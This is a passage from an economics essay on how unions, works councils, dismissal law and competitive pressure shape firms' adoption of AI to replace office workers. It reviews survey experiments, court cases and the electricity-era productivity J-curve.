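Workers without a strong contract can still complain publicly, but this may make automation more attractive to their employer. Li, Huang and Shi (2025), in *Forced to Change?*, studied US public companies from 2010 to 2018 and found that they invested more in AI after the media exposed labour problems. The companies did not increase other information technology spending or general investment in the same way.

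The evidence suggests these companies wanted to replace workers, particularly highly skilled ones. After investing in AI, they used less labour and received less media coverage of labour problems. The University of Miami's *Labor feeling the squeeze from AI's advance* (2025) describes how IBM invested more in AI to automate skilled work after reports of pay violations and discrimination. Shi says companies may fix the problem in the short term but find it costly, and later look for ways to replace the workers.

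This may be consistent with the finding that unions reduce AI investment, because bad publicity and union contracts affect employers differently. Publicity makes it more expensive to keep treating workers badly, but it doesn't give them any right to block a new system. A union contract can both raise that expense and give workers that right. The study of media coverage also predates ChatGPT, and companies in the news for labour problems may differ from others in ways its data don't capture.

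### Works councils in Germany

A works council is a committee that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. In Germany, any workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect one. The council can object to a dismissal, and the employer then needs a labour court to overrule it. In 2015, councils covered 9% of workers at plants with 5 to 50 employees and 89% at plants with more than 500.

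The best evidence on how works councils affect automation comes from factory robots. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They compared production workers at these plants with similar workers elsewhere, separately for plants with and without works councils. At plants with a council, installing robots made existing workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs. They found no such effect at plants without one.

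Older workers gained most, with an employment rate about 2 percentage points higher in later years. Councils also prevented pay cuts for older workers and those doing routine manual tasks, which left their wages about 3.5% higher.

Plants with councils still bought robots, but they bought better ones, trained more of their workers during the change and had faster productivity growth afterwards. If a council makes dismissals harder, a robot that only slightly reduces costs may no longer be worth buying, so the employer has to look for one that raises output more.

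The same may not happen with AI in offices. A robot often takes several months to install, which gives workers time to retrain, while a company can give thousands of office staff access to an AI agent on the same day. The study also followed existing employees, so it does not show whether plants with councils hired fewer new workers.

German law gives works councils more power over AI that monitors employees than over workforce planning. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) advises employers that councils can veto AI that can monitor employees' performance or behaviour. Councils also have the right to discuss the employer's workforce plans and suggest ways to protect jobs, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A council might therefore block software that records how fast clerks work but have less control over a plan to hire fewer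 clerks.

AI could also weaken works councils themselves. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* reports that three regional courts have ruled that workers cannot elect a council at a site where an app gives the instructions and there is no established human management. If a company replaced its local managers with AI, the remaining staff might lose their right to a council.

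### Dismissal law

Companies in countries with stricter dismissal laws tend to use less AI. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, 2026) finds that this pattern is strongest among large, established firms and weaker for digital tools that a firm can add without reorganising its staff. Countries with strict laws may differ in other ways that slow adoption, but the result fits the idea that companies hesitate to buy technology if they can't easily cut or move staff afterwards.

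Two Chinese cases show how the law can make employers bear more of the cost. A worker named Zhou checked the output of AI models for a technology company in Hangzhou, earning 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When AI took over the work, the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company ended his contract, offering 311,695 yuan in compensation. He sought more through arbitration and won. The company then lost in two courts, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026).

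Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract after a major change in objective circumstances, such as a merger or relocation. The appeal court ruled that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change, and that a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* reports that the court ordered compensation of over 260,000 yuan, presumably in addition to the original offer.

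In an earlier case in Beijing, an arbitration panel ruled for a map data worker whose employer had also replaced him with AI. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) reports that the panel considered the switch to AI a business choice, not an event outside the company's control. The panel said the company had shifted the cost of the change onto the worker.

These rulings make it more expensive to replace an existing employee. But if Zhou had resigned, his employer could have given his work to AI and left the post empty without having to justify a dismissal.

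### Professional licences and public employment

A professional licence can protect a job by reserving certain acts for licence holders. For example, AI may be able to check whether a patient should get another prescription, but the law can still require a licensed person to approve it. This may be why Anthropic found no sign of people using Claude to authorise drug refills.

A licensing requirement may protect senior staff more than juniors in the same profession. A law firm that needs a qualified lawyer to sign a document can still use AI for the research that a paralegal or trainee used to do. Licences can also raise pay, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument implies that higher pay gives employers a stronger reason to automate any work the law does not reserve for licence holders.

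Public employment also protects workers, but US government employers still announced large job cuts in 2025. Rules that make it hard to dismiss individuals may protect workers less when politicians decide to shrink a whole department. A government can also leave posts empty when staff retire.

### Workers' knowledge and quiet resistance

Workers have some informal power because a company often needs their help to automate their jobs. A manual may explain how to process an ordinary insurance claim, but the staff may be the only people who know what to do when a form is incomplete or a customer has two policies. If they refuse to explain, the company may buy a system that handles the easy cases and fails on the rest.

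In the Commonwealth Bank dispute, staff also knew whether the bank's explanation for the job cuts was true. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank claimed that its voice bot had reduced the number of calls, but employees told the union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's employment tribunal for refusing to share the figures, and the bank later reversed the cuts.

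This kind of power can disappear once a company has recorded what its workers know. Zhou had been helping to make AI models more accurate before they took over his work. The Hangzhou government also describes media reports of a Shandong company using an AI replica of a former employee to keep doing his tasks. An employee who teaches an AI system to handle difficult cases may therefore be safe during the project but at greater risk when it ends.

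Workers have more bargaining power when they are hard to replace. Findeisen and colleagues found that where recruitment was difficult, employers kept about as many workers without a works council as with one. A slowdown in hiring could reduce office staff's bargaining power, since employers can find replacements more easily when many people are looking for work.

Some employees may also hide their use of AI. Suppose eight clerks each use a chatbot to finish eight hours' work in six. If they tell their manager, the company may realise that six clerks could do the same work. If they keep quiet, each gains two easier hours a day. Their incentive to be open depends on whether they expect to share the benefit or lose their jobs.

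Surveys don't show how many workers hide their use of AI. In Gallup's February survey, more employees reported using AI at work than said their organisation had introduced it. Some may have been hiding their use, but others may have used a free chatbot openly or not known about their employer's plans. Concealment would make official adoption figures too low, and it would delay job cuts because managers would not know how much time AI was saving.

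### Why executives may be the last to go

Executives decide whose work to automate, but the board can dismiss them. Saving money is a weaker reason to do so than their salaries suggest. In a company with 10,000 employees who cost an average of $100,000 each, a chief executive on $5 million accounts for about 0.5% of the wage bill. Cutting 5% of the other jobs would save ten times as much as eliminating the chief executive's salary. In Drago's account, boards replace executives because AI would run the company better, rather than to save money.

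The law is a stronger barrier to automating jobs at the top of a company than jobs in the layers below. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company, or people doing equivalent jobs, to certify its financial reports. They can face prosecution if they knowingly certify a false one.

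These rules would prevent Drago's last stage, in which a company automates every post. In a footnote, he accepts that legal barriers should prevent companies owned by AI agents for a very long time, and perhaps forever. But he also thinks that markets often find a way around such barriers when a different arrangement would perform better.

A company could meet many of these requirements with very few people. A board might keep one chief executive to sign the accounts and answer to regulators, while AI did most of the other executives' work. That executive could approve the AI's recommendations without understanding them well enough to object. Directors have a personal reason to resist this, because shareholders could sue them if they failed to oversee the business properly.

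## Does competition push companies to adopt AI?

Executives can choose not to automate jobs, but competition may make that choice hard to sustain. Drago's argument depends on this pressure, because he expects reluctant companies to automate once their competitors have. Competition could push a company towards AI in four ways. Rivals that use AI can charge less. Their investment may convince other firms that AI works. Investors may press directors to match rivals. And firms that refuse to adopt AI may close, leaving the market to those that use it.

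### How AI lets a rival undercut

Suppose two firms sell the same product for 100. Each spends 60 per unit on wages and 35 on other costs, which leaves a profit of 5. One firm then automates a fifth of its labour, replacing 12 of wages with AI that costs 30% as much, or 3.6. It saves 8.4 per unit.

| Firm | Price | Wages | AI | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm, before AI | 100 | 60 | 0 | 35 | 5 |
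| With AI, same price | 100 | 48 | 3.6 | 35 | 13.4 |
| With AI, lower price | 95 | 48 | 3.6 | 35 | 8.4 |
| Without AI, matching that price | 95 | 60 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| With AI, lower still | 91.6 | 48 | 3.6 | 35 | 5 |
| Without AI, matching that price | 91.6 | 60 | 0 | 35 | −3.4 |

At a price of 95, the firm with AI makes more profit than before, and its competitor makes none. At 91.6, the firm with AI still makes its original profit of 5 per sale, while its competitor loses 3.4. If both firms adopt AI and competition lowers the price to 91.6, each makes its original profit and customers get the whole saving.

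However, the firm with AI may not want to cut its price. It earns 13.4 per unit at a price of 100 and 8.4 at 95, so the cut raises its profit only if it sells about 60% more. A small firm with dozens of competitors might manage that. A firm that already has half the market would have to take about 80% of it, unless the lower price attracted new buyers. Where there are few competitors, the firm with AI may keep charging 100, and the firm without AI can keep earning 5 per unit.

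Loyal customers also weaken the pressure to adopt AI. If the firm without AI keeps its price at 100 and loses only a tenth of its customers, its profit falls by a tenth, whereas matching the price of 95 would leave it with no profit.

Integration costs can prevent the price cut. Suppose fitting AI into the firm's work costs 400,000. A firm that sells 10,000 units a year saves 84,000 a year and needs nearly five years to recover the money. A firm that sells 200,000 units saves 1.68 million a year, so it would recover the money within a year even if integration cost four times as much. Some integration costs are ongoing. If people have to check the AI's work at a cost of 5 per unit, the saving falls from 8.4 to 3.4 per unit, and the firm would have to sell about two and a half times as much to gain from a price of 95.

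In this example, AI would save the reluctant firm 8.4 per unit whether or not its rival had adopted it. But once the rival cuts its price, the firm's profit falls from 5 to zero if it does nothing. Competition should therefore matter most where managers have their own reasons to avoid automation. A chief executive who dislikes layoffs, or a department head who wants to keep a large team, can put off automation while the firm is making a profit.

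A rival's adoption can even make AI less attractive. If the rival takes 3,000 of the smaller firm's 10,000 customers for good, AI would save the smaller firm only 58,800 a year, and the firm would need nearly seven years to recover the integration cost. But if AI would help the firm win those customers back, it has more reason to invest than before. Economists call it strategic complementarity when one firm's investment makes its rivals want to invest more, and whether AI has this effect is an empirical question.

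Some evidence suggests that AI affects prices. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports an experiment in which German firms already using AI cut their prices after learning how many others in their industry had adopted it. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) reports that Italian firms using AI expected smaller increases in their own prices than other firms did. The Italian result is weaker evidence because adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect their prices.

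### Learning from rivals

A rival's investment is also a sign that AI may be worth buying. A law firm that doubts whether AI can check contracts may change its mind when three similar firms pay for it, even if it has lost no clients to them.

Baumann and colleagues include both motives in a model of how much a firm invests. For a single country, it reduces to this:

firm's investment = (1 − λ) × expected return + λ × expected investment by rivals

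Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly rivals' investment affects the firm's payoff. Suppose λ is 0.5, the firm expects a return of 10, and it thinks its rivals will invest 4. It invests 7. If it then learns that they will invest 8, it raises its investment to 9 to keep up. If it also takes the news as evidence that the return is 12, it invests 10.

The two motives have different consequences for Drago's argument. A firm that fears losing customers has to respond even if it doubts that AI is good for the industry. A firm that copies its rivals because they seem to know something may stop when the rivals' projects disappoint. It may also copy a mistake, since the rivals could have been copying someone else.

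### The European Central Bank experiment

Baumann and colleagues ran a trial within a regular European Central Bank survey to test how firms respond to rivals. Senior managers answer the survey, mostly by telephone. *Innovation Across Borders*, the trial's registration, gives the dates as 19 November to 15 December 2025. The analysis covers 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries.

Each manager first guessed what share of firms of similar size in the same sector had invested in AI by June 2025, in the manager's own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers told a random half of the managers the actual shares, taken from an earlier round of the survey. All the managers then estimated how many similar firms would invest in AI over the next twelve months, and what share of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

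Some of the "actual" shares were rough because they came from small groups of firms. The researchers had sorted the earlier respondents into 96 groups by country, sector and size, averaging 56 firms each, but the 75% figure for larger Finnish construction firms came from only eight firms.

Most managers guessed too low. Baumann and colleagues put the average error at more than 20 percentage points in their summary, but at 14 points for domestic rivals and 7 for foreign rivals in the main text. Their data fit the lower figures better. The average guess about domestic rivals was about 16%, while about 28% of firms had invested, a gap of 12 points.

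Even an error of that size suggests that price competition from AI was still weak. If rivals using AI had been taking many of these firms' customers by late 2025, managers would have had a strong reason to find out what those rivals were doing.

The information changed both expectations and plans:

| Average answer | Not told | Told | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rivals expected to invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% | 4.3 points |
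| Rivals in Germany, France and Italy expected to invest in AI | 28.2% | 31.5% | 3.3 points |
| Share of own investment planned for AI | 8.33% | 10.13% | 1.8 points |

After seeing the new figures, managers moved their estimates about a third of the way toward them. A manager who had guessed 10% and then heard that the answer was 30% would revise that guess to about 17%.

To separate the effects of domestic and foreign rivals, the researchers compared firms that had made similar errors but differed in whether they heard the true figures. Suppose two managers guess 20 points too low, and only one hears the answer. If that manager then expects the share of domestic rivals investing to be 10 points higher, and plans to put 5.7 points more of the firm's investment into AI, the planned AI share rises by 0.57 points for each point increase in the expected share of rivals.

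The estimated response to domestic rivals was 0.570. The estimate for foreign rivals was −0.224, which is not statistically different from zero. Multiplying these estimates by the changes in expectations gives a rise of 2.5 points and a fall of 0.7, or 1.7 points in total after rounding, close to the overall 1.8 that the researchers observed.

The difference between domestic and foreign rivals fits both motives. A Portuguese accountancy firm is unlikely to lose clients to a German one, and it may also doubt that a tool suited to German tax law would work in Portugal. Baumann and colleagues found no significant response to foreign rivals even in industries whose products trade easily across borders, where firms might be more likely to respond, but their estimate for those industries is imprecise.

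The response is large relative to firms' existing plans but small in euros. A firm that invests €200,000 a year would move an extra €3,600 into AI. More than half of the firms had fewer than 15 employees, so most are unlike the large office employers in Drago's argument. In the half of the sample with more employees, the response to domestic rivals was 0.385, about two thirds of the overall figure.

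### Spending more on AI or starting to use it

Drago's argument depends on competition pushing reluctant firms to adopt AI, and the experiment gives little support for that. Most of the increase in planned AI investment came from firms that already used AI. For each point by which these firms had underestimated the figure for domestic rivals, learning the true figure raised the share of investment they planned for AI by 0.175 points. Among firms that did not use AI, the increase was 0.022 points, which could easily be due to chance.

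Firms without AI had also barely changed their expectations about domestic rivals after hearing the domestic figure, so the experiment can't show how they would react if they believed their competitors were moving ahead. They may have paid less attention to news about a technology they considered irrelevant. The most common reasons firms gave for using little or no AI were that it was not useful to them and that they lacked the skills.

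Baumann and colleagues also tested whether the information made firms more likely to plan any AI investment. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant. About three quarters of the firms that heard no figures already planned to invest, which left limited room for an increase.

Most firms also did not use AI mainly to replace staff. When asked for their two main reasons for using it, 28% of firms chose improving their core work, 25% chose improving supporting tasks such as administration, and 12% chose reducing staff costs. A firm that spends more on AI because of its rivals may therefore use it to help its workers. In that case, the price example above, in which AI replaces a fifth of the workers, would not apply.

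### Do firms respond more where competition is stronger?

If fear of rivals drives investment, firms in the most competitive markets should respond most to rivals. Baumann and colleagues used sales data to measure concentration, or how far a few firms dominate a market. The response to domestic rivals was 0.803 in less concentrated markets and 0.418 in more concentrated ones. Smaller firms, which probably face more competition, also responded more strongly than larger ones.

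The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than the two figures make it look. The gap between them is smaller than its margin of error. The information had nearly the same effect on investment plans in both kinds of market, at 0.144 points for each point of underestimation in less concentrated markets and 0.135 in more concentrated ones. But managers in less concentrated markets changed their expectations only about half as much as those in more concentrated ones, and dividing a similar effect on plans by a smaller change in beliefs gives a larger response.

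The response to domestic rivals was 0.835 in countries with low union membership and 0.322 in those with high membership. This would fit the earlier evidence that unions reduce AI investment, but the figure for low-membership countries is also too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

### The Bank of Italy experiment

In an Italian experiment, telling firms about similar firms' use of advanced technology had no detectable effect on their plans to use AI. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, studied about 3,080 firms with at least 20 employees that took part in a Bank of Italy survey between February and May 2025. A random half received figures on how many firms of similar size in their sector used advanced technology. All the firms then reported whether they intended to use robots, generative AI or predictive AI (which makes forecasts from data, such as how much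 stock a shop will need) by 2027.

Firms had underestimated their rivals' use of these technologies by an average of 24.6 points. The information raised the share of rivals they expected to use them from 19.3% to 27.4%, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and plans to use generative AI fell by 0.2, but neither change was statistically significant. The margins of error include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on AI similar to the effect on robots.

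Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI plans had less room to grow because about half of the firms already intended to use AI. They add that news about robots may have seemed more urgent because most firms with robots used them extensively, while many rivals were only experimenting with AI.

The design could also explain part of the difference. Firms received one combined figure for rivals using AI, robots or both, whereas Baumann and colleagues gave firms figures about AI alone. A manufacturer that heard the combined figure might have thought mainly of robots and learned little about AI.

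The two experiments also measured different decisions. The Italian one recorded whether a firm planned to use AI at all, while the European one mainly measured how much of its investment a firm planned to put into AI. The European experiment also found no significant effect on the decision to invest at all. Together, they suggest that news of rivals' adoption leads existing users to spend more, but it remains uncertain whether such news brings in new ones.

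They disagree about concentrated markets. Cullen and colleagues found that the response in plans for robots was slightly stronger in more concentrated markets (0.734) than in less concentrated ones (0.567), though the difference could be due to chance. If competition were the only motive, the response should have been much weaker in the more concentrated markets, so they conclude that firms must also have been learning from their rivals.

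One weakness of the Italian experiment is that about 95% of the firms answered in a form that let them correct their first guess after seeing the true figure, and some seem to have done so. The researchers therefore had to estimate what those firms had originally believed. This affects the detailed results more than the simple comparison between firms that did and did not receive the information.

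### Plans and actual spending

Both experiments measured plans, which managers can report without acting on them. A manager who has just heard that 40% of similar firms invest in AI may report higher plans to avoid seeming behind. But if that fully explained the results, figures about foreign rivals should also have raised plans in the European experiment, and the Italian firms should have reported higher plans for AI as well as for robots.

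A firm that sincerely plans to adopt AI may not follow through, because it finds that AI costs more than it expected, loses access to credit, or changes its mind. But firms can also do more than they planned. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US businesses using AI in early December 2026 was higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

Menkhoff's German experiment is more useful here because it followed firms over time. *Firms' AI Adoption*, which appears to be its registration, describes three groups: one received no information, one heard about studies in which generative AI greatly improved productivity, and one heard how many firms in its industry had adopted AI. A year later, firms that had received information were more likely to have adopted AI if the person answering the survey had a lot of authority over decisions.

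This shows that a small amount of information can change what firms do, at least when it reaches the right person. But Menkhoff links the later adoption to stronger beliefs in AI's effect on productivity, which both kinds of information produced. This fits learning better than fear of losing customers. Firms that had not yet adopted AI also became more optimistic about their own business after hearing about rivals' adoption, whereas fear would normally make them more pessimistic.

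The Italian researchers also hope to check whether firms that received the information actually went on to use more AI. Some of the firms will answer the survey again a year later, according to the trial's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*.

### What else drives adoption

Competition is only one influence on whether a firm adopts AI. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared adoption across 24 industries in 15 European Union countries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms reported that AI did not fit their business, because they lacked data or expertise, their systems were incompatible, or they saw no use for it. This link strengthened over the period, while the links with cost and with legal and privacy worries weakened.

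Adoption was higher where firms had invested more in computing skills and in organisational capital, which includes management know-how and working methods. These results suggest that firms still have to pay to integrate AI even as AI prices fall. Competition can give a firm a reason to pay for integration, but it can't quickly provide clean data or experienced managers.

Cette and colleagues also found lower adoption in industries that buy heavily from suppliers protected from competition, such as those in energy, communications and business services. Protected suppliers may charge more, which makes AI more expensive to run, or offer poorer services. This is evidence that competition among a firm's suppliers matters, but it doesn't show whether competition from the firm's own rivals does.

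Strict rules on hiring and dismissal were associated with lower AI adoption in industries where staff change jobs often. Having many workers under 25 or over 50 was also associated with lower adoption, though age mattered less in industries highly exposed to AI. These are all correlations, and the causation could sometimes run the other way. For instance, firms may notice a skills shortage only after they start using AI.

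Ropele and Tagliabracci found that AI was more common among larger Italian firms and those with higher labour costs. The price example predicts both patterns, because a large firm can spread integration costs over more sales and a firm with high wages saves more by automating. These reasons apply even if no rival has adopted AI.

### Investors and directors

Investors can press a firm to adopt AI even when its customers stay. If the price remains at 100, a firm with AI earns 13.4 per unit and one without it earns 5, and shareholders who own both will ask why the second earns less. If companies in the industry sell for ten times their yearly profit, the firm without AI is worth 50 for each unit it sells in a year, and it could be worth 134 with AI. A buyer could pay well above its current value, automate the work and still profit, as long as integration didn't cost too much.

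Pressure from investors is weak where owners run the business themselves. In the European Central Bank experiment, 46% of firms belonged to families or groups of entrepreneurs, 34% had a single owner, and fewer than 2% had public shareholders. Large office employers are more likely to have outside investors, so this pressure matters more for the companies Drago describes. But investors don't always reward automation. Block's shares rose sharply after its layoffs in February 2026, though Goldman Sachs found that shares now fall on average when companies present layoffs as automation or restructuring.

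Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026), in *Adopt or Be Undercut*, goes further and argues that directors are in effect obliged to adopt AI. The paper reasons that directors have a duty to run a company efficiently, and that when rivals use AI, a company needs lower costs to count as efficient. Adopting AI then becomes the minimum that the duty requires, and companies that fall short gradually lose ground to competitors. On this view, firms that only use AI to help existing staff eventually lose to firms built around it.

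Company law leaves directors room to reject AI. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires them to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to make the company succeed for its shareholders. They must also consider the long-term effects of their decisions and the interests of employees. Courts in Delaware generally do not overrule directors who informed themselves properly, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith. A board could therefore study an AI system, decide that it was unreliable or would drive away customers, and lawfully reject it.

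Directors would be in a weaker position if they had never considered AI while rivals halved their costs. The duty of care may therefore require boards to consider AI, but not to buy it. Shareholders who dislike the decision are more likely to replace the directors or sell their shares than to win a lawsuit. The stronger part of Ziekenoppasser-Powell's argument is economic, and it depends on the same conditions as the price example.

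### When firms without AI close

Competition can spread AI even if no manager changes their mind about using it. Suppose the price falls to 91.6. A firm without AI that sells 100,000 units a year would then lose 340,000 a year, so savings of 1 million would last about three years. When it closes, its customers move to firms that use AI, and those firms' share of the market grows.

Competition can be slow to push a firm to adopt AI, because the firm may have savings, own its building outright or have an owner willing to accept low pay. A firm that adopts AI two years after its rivals may also pay less for it and avoid their mistakes. It will fail only if it runs out of money or customers before it catches up.

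Surveys of companies' plans are a poor way to measure whether competition pushes them to adopt AI, because firms that have closed can't answer. Comparing firms that already use AI can also mislead, because those that wasted money on it and failed are missing too.

### Monopolies, governments and charities

A monopoly could save 8.4 per unit by adopting AI and could learn from companies in other markets, but no rival will undercut it if it waits. For monopolies whose prices are regulated, such as many water companies, the incentive to adopt depends largely on how the regulator sets prices. If the regulator lets a company charge its costs plus a profit of 5, adopting AI would lower its price to 91.6 and leave its profit unchanged. If the regulator fixes the price at 100 for five years, the company keeps the saving until the next review and has a strong reason to automate.

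Ziekenoppasser-Powell also applies the efficiency argument to public bodies, such as British courts. But courts have no shareholders and no competitors that could take their cases by charging less. Pressure on governments comes mainly from budgets and voters. If a tax office had the same costs as the firms in the example, automating a fifth of its labour would cut its spending by almost 9%. That would appeal to a finance minister looking for savings, but an office with a secure budget could put off automating for years.

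Governments can bring competition back by paying companies to do the work. If a city asks for bids to run its parking appeals, a contractor that uses AI can offer a lower price than one that doesn't. City employees may then lose work to AI even though their own department never adopted it.

Charities compete for donations, grants and public contracts. A charity bidding to run a telephone helpline faces much the same pressure to cut costs as a company, while one with loyal donors can take longer to adopt AI. Charities also have no owners to pay profits to, so they can spend any savings on answering more calls, which may require keeping their staff.

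## Must companies reorganise to gain from AI, and do those that do not fall behind?

A company that buys AI to keep up with its rivals may gain little if everyone keeps working as before. Paul Cheek, in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*, argues that companies are most likely to fall behind if they keep people in decisions a machine could make, such as adjusting prices or routing deliveries. Cheek, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, blames hierarchies in which the market may change while information travels up to executives and decisions travel back down. Drago and Laine's imaginary chief executive also finds that people slow the AI down. But Cheek is promoting a book, and one of his main examples, a car's automatic emergency brake, is very different from office work.

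### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step that limits how much a whole process can produce. Suppose a software company has six employees who write new features, three who test them and three who approve them for release. Each writer finishes two features a week, and each tester or approver handles four, so the company releases 12 a week. AI then makes the writers three times as fast. They finish 36 features a week, but the company still releases only 12, and the other 24 join a queue for testing.

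To release more, the company has to move people. If three employees write and the other nine split their time equally between testing and approval, it can release 18 features a week. Tripling the speed of writing therefore raises output by 50%, but only after the company reorganises. If customers want no more than 12 features, the company could instead keep two writers and cut the other four.

A similar problem arises with quality when a product needs every step done well. If a process has ten steps and people get each one right 99% of the time, about 90% of the products have no faults. If AI does five of the steps perfectly, the share without faults rises only to 95%, because people still make mistakes in the other five. If AI gets those five steps right only 95% of the time, it falls to 74%. The company then has to add checks, which take up some of the time AI saved.

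Bottlenecks may explain why coding activity on GitHub has grown much faster than the number of finished products. A large trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, also suggests that a new tool may not change much by itself. Emanuel and other researchers followed 7,137 office workers for six months, according to Rice and Guerrini (2026) in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*. Those who used the assistant spent two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in how many tasks those workers did or which ones.

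### How factories gained from electricity

The best-known example of a technology that required reorganisation is electric power in American factories. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

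Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881, and factories were using electric motors within a few years (David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). At first, most factories replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance away, but the work on the factory floor had not changed.

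From the mid-1890s, some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how factories could then put machines in the order of the work, usually on a single floor, so that materials moved through faster. Without heavy shafts overhead, the buildings could be lighter. A manager could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

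Factories took decades to adopt electric motors, which provided about 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 11% in 1904, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Output per hour of work rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919, then by 72% in the next ten, according to Devine's figures. David found that the spread of unit drive was strongly associated with the productivity surge of the 1920s.

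Manufacturers delayed mainly because they already had factories that worked. Tearing down a sound building to save on shafts and belts was rarely profitable. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new factories.

Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which also raised productivity.

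Reorganising made factories more productive, but a business could survive for a long time without it. Devine notes that some factories were still using a motor to turn the old shafts in the 1960s, about eighty years after the first factory motors.

Something similar happened when offices adopted personal computers. David argues that in the 1980s companies chose flexible, general-purpose computers over machines built for one job, such as word processing. Employees produced better-looking documents, but companies made little progress in changing how groups worked together. Even a business letter came to involve style sheets, backups and technical support. A chatbot that employees use however they like could have similarly limited effects.

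The comparison with electricity may exaggerate how long AI will take. An insurer can change how it handles claims without rebuilding its office, and AI can help write the software that connects its systems. But the insurer may still have to clean up its records, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for errors.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why a useful new technology may at first seem to make companies less productive. Companies spend money and staff time redesigning work, training people and adapting software. These investments are valuable, but most do not appear in company accounts or national statistics.

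Economists usually estimate productivity growth by subtracting the growth in labour and capital from the growth in output:

productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share × labour growth) − (capital's share × capital growth)

Suppose labour and capital, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, each grow by 2% while sales grow by 1%. Measured productivity falls by 1%. But suppose some employees spent the year designing a better way to work, and their design is worth 2% of the previous year's output. If statisticians had counted the design as output, output would have grown by 3% and productivity by 1%.

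Later the error reverses. The new way of working raises sales, but because nobody recorded it as an investment, statisticians count the whole gain as a rise in productivity. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error looks roughly like a J. The error disappears once the company's hidden investment settles at a steady rate.

The researchers estimated this hidden investment from share prices. If companies' market value rises by $30 million for every $10 million they spend on computers, investors are probably also valuing the training and new working methods that came with them. The method is imperfect because share prices can be too optimistic. In the version published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures after adjusting for hidden investment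 linked to computers and software. The effects of AI were "small but growing", though that was before companies had language models that could do much office work.

Productivity can also actually fall. Cheek warns that when a company first uses an AI agent, checking the agent's work may take longer than doing the work would have. He says companies that keep going eventually trust the agent enough to stop checking everything. But a company whose AI project is failing would look the same in the first year, so only later gains can show that the J-curve explains the disappointing early results.

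### What happened before and after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini looked for a J-curve in the accounts of 13,331 listed companies around the world from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model to search 340,361 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for signs that the company was using or investing in AI. The model's classifications matched human judgements on 87% of 500 test sentences. They counted a company as an adopter once its calls had shown such signs for two quarters in a row.

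Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other companies before they adopted AI, so the researchers matched 1,296 of them with companies in the same sector that never adopted it but had similar size, growth, profits and debt. In an earlier draft, they found no effect on employment without matching, but with matching they found that adopters' employment grew about 1.1 percentage points less per year.

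The table shows, in percentage points, how adopters' annual growth differed from that of the matched companies before and after the last quarter of 2022.

| Growth in | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 |

Before ChatGPT, adopters' revenue grew more slowly than that of similar companies, but their employment did not clearly differ. Afterwards their employment grew more slowly, and the gap in revenue disappeared. Rice and Guerrini see this as a J-curve, with the costs coming first and the gains now beginning. They also think generative AI is better than earlier AI at replacing labour.

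The evidence for the upturn is weak. The rise in revenue per employee is only marginally significant, and nearly half of it comes from slower growth in employment. Adopters' profit margins also seem to improve after ChatGPT's release, but they were already diverging from those of other companies before adoption.

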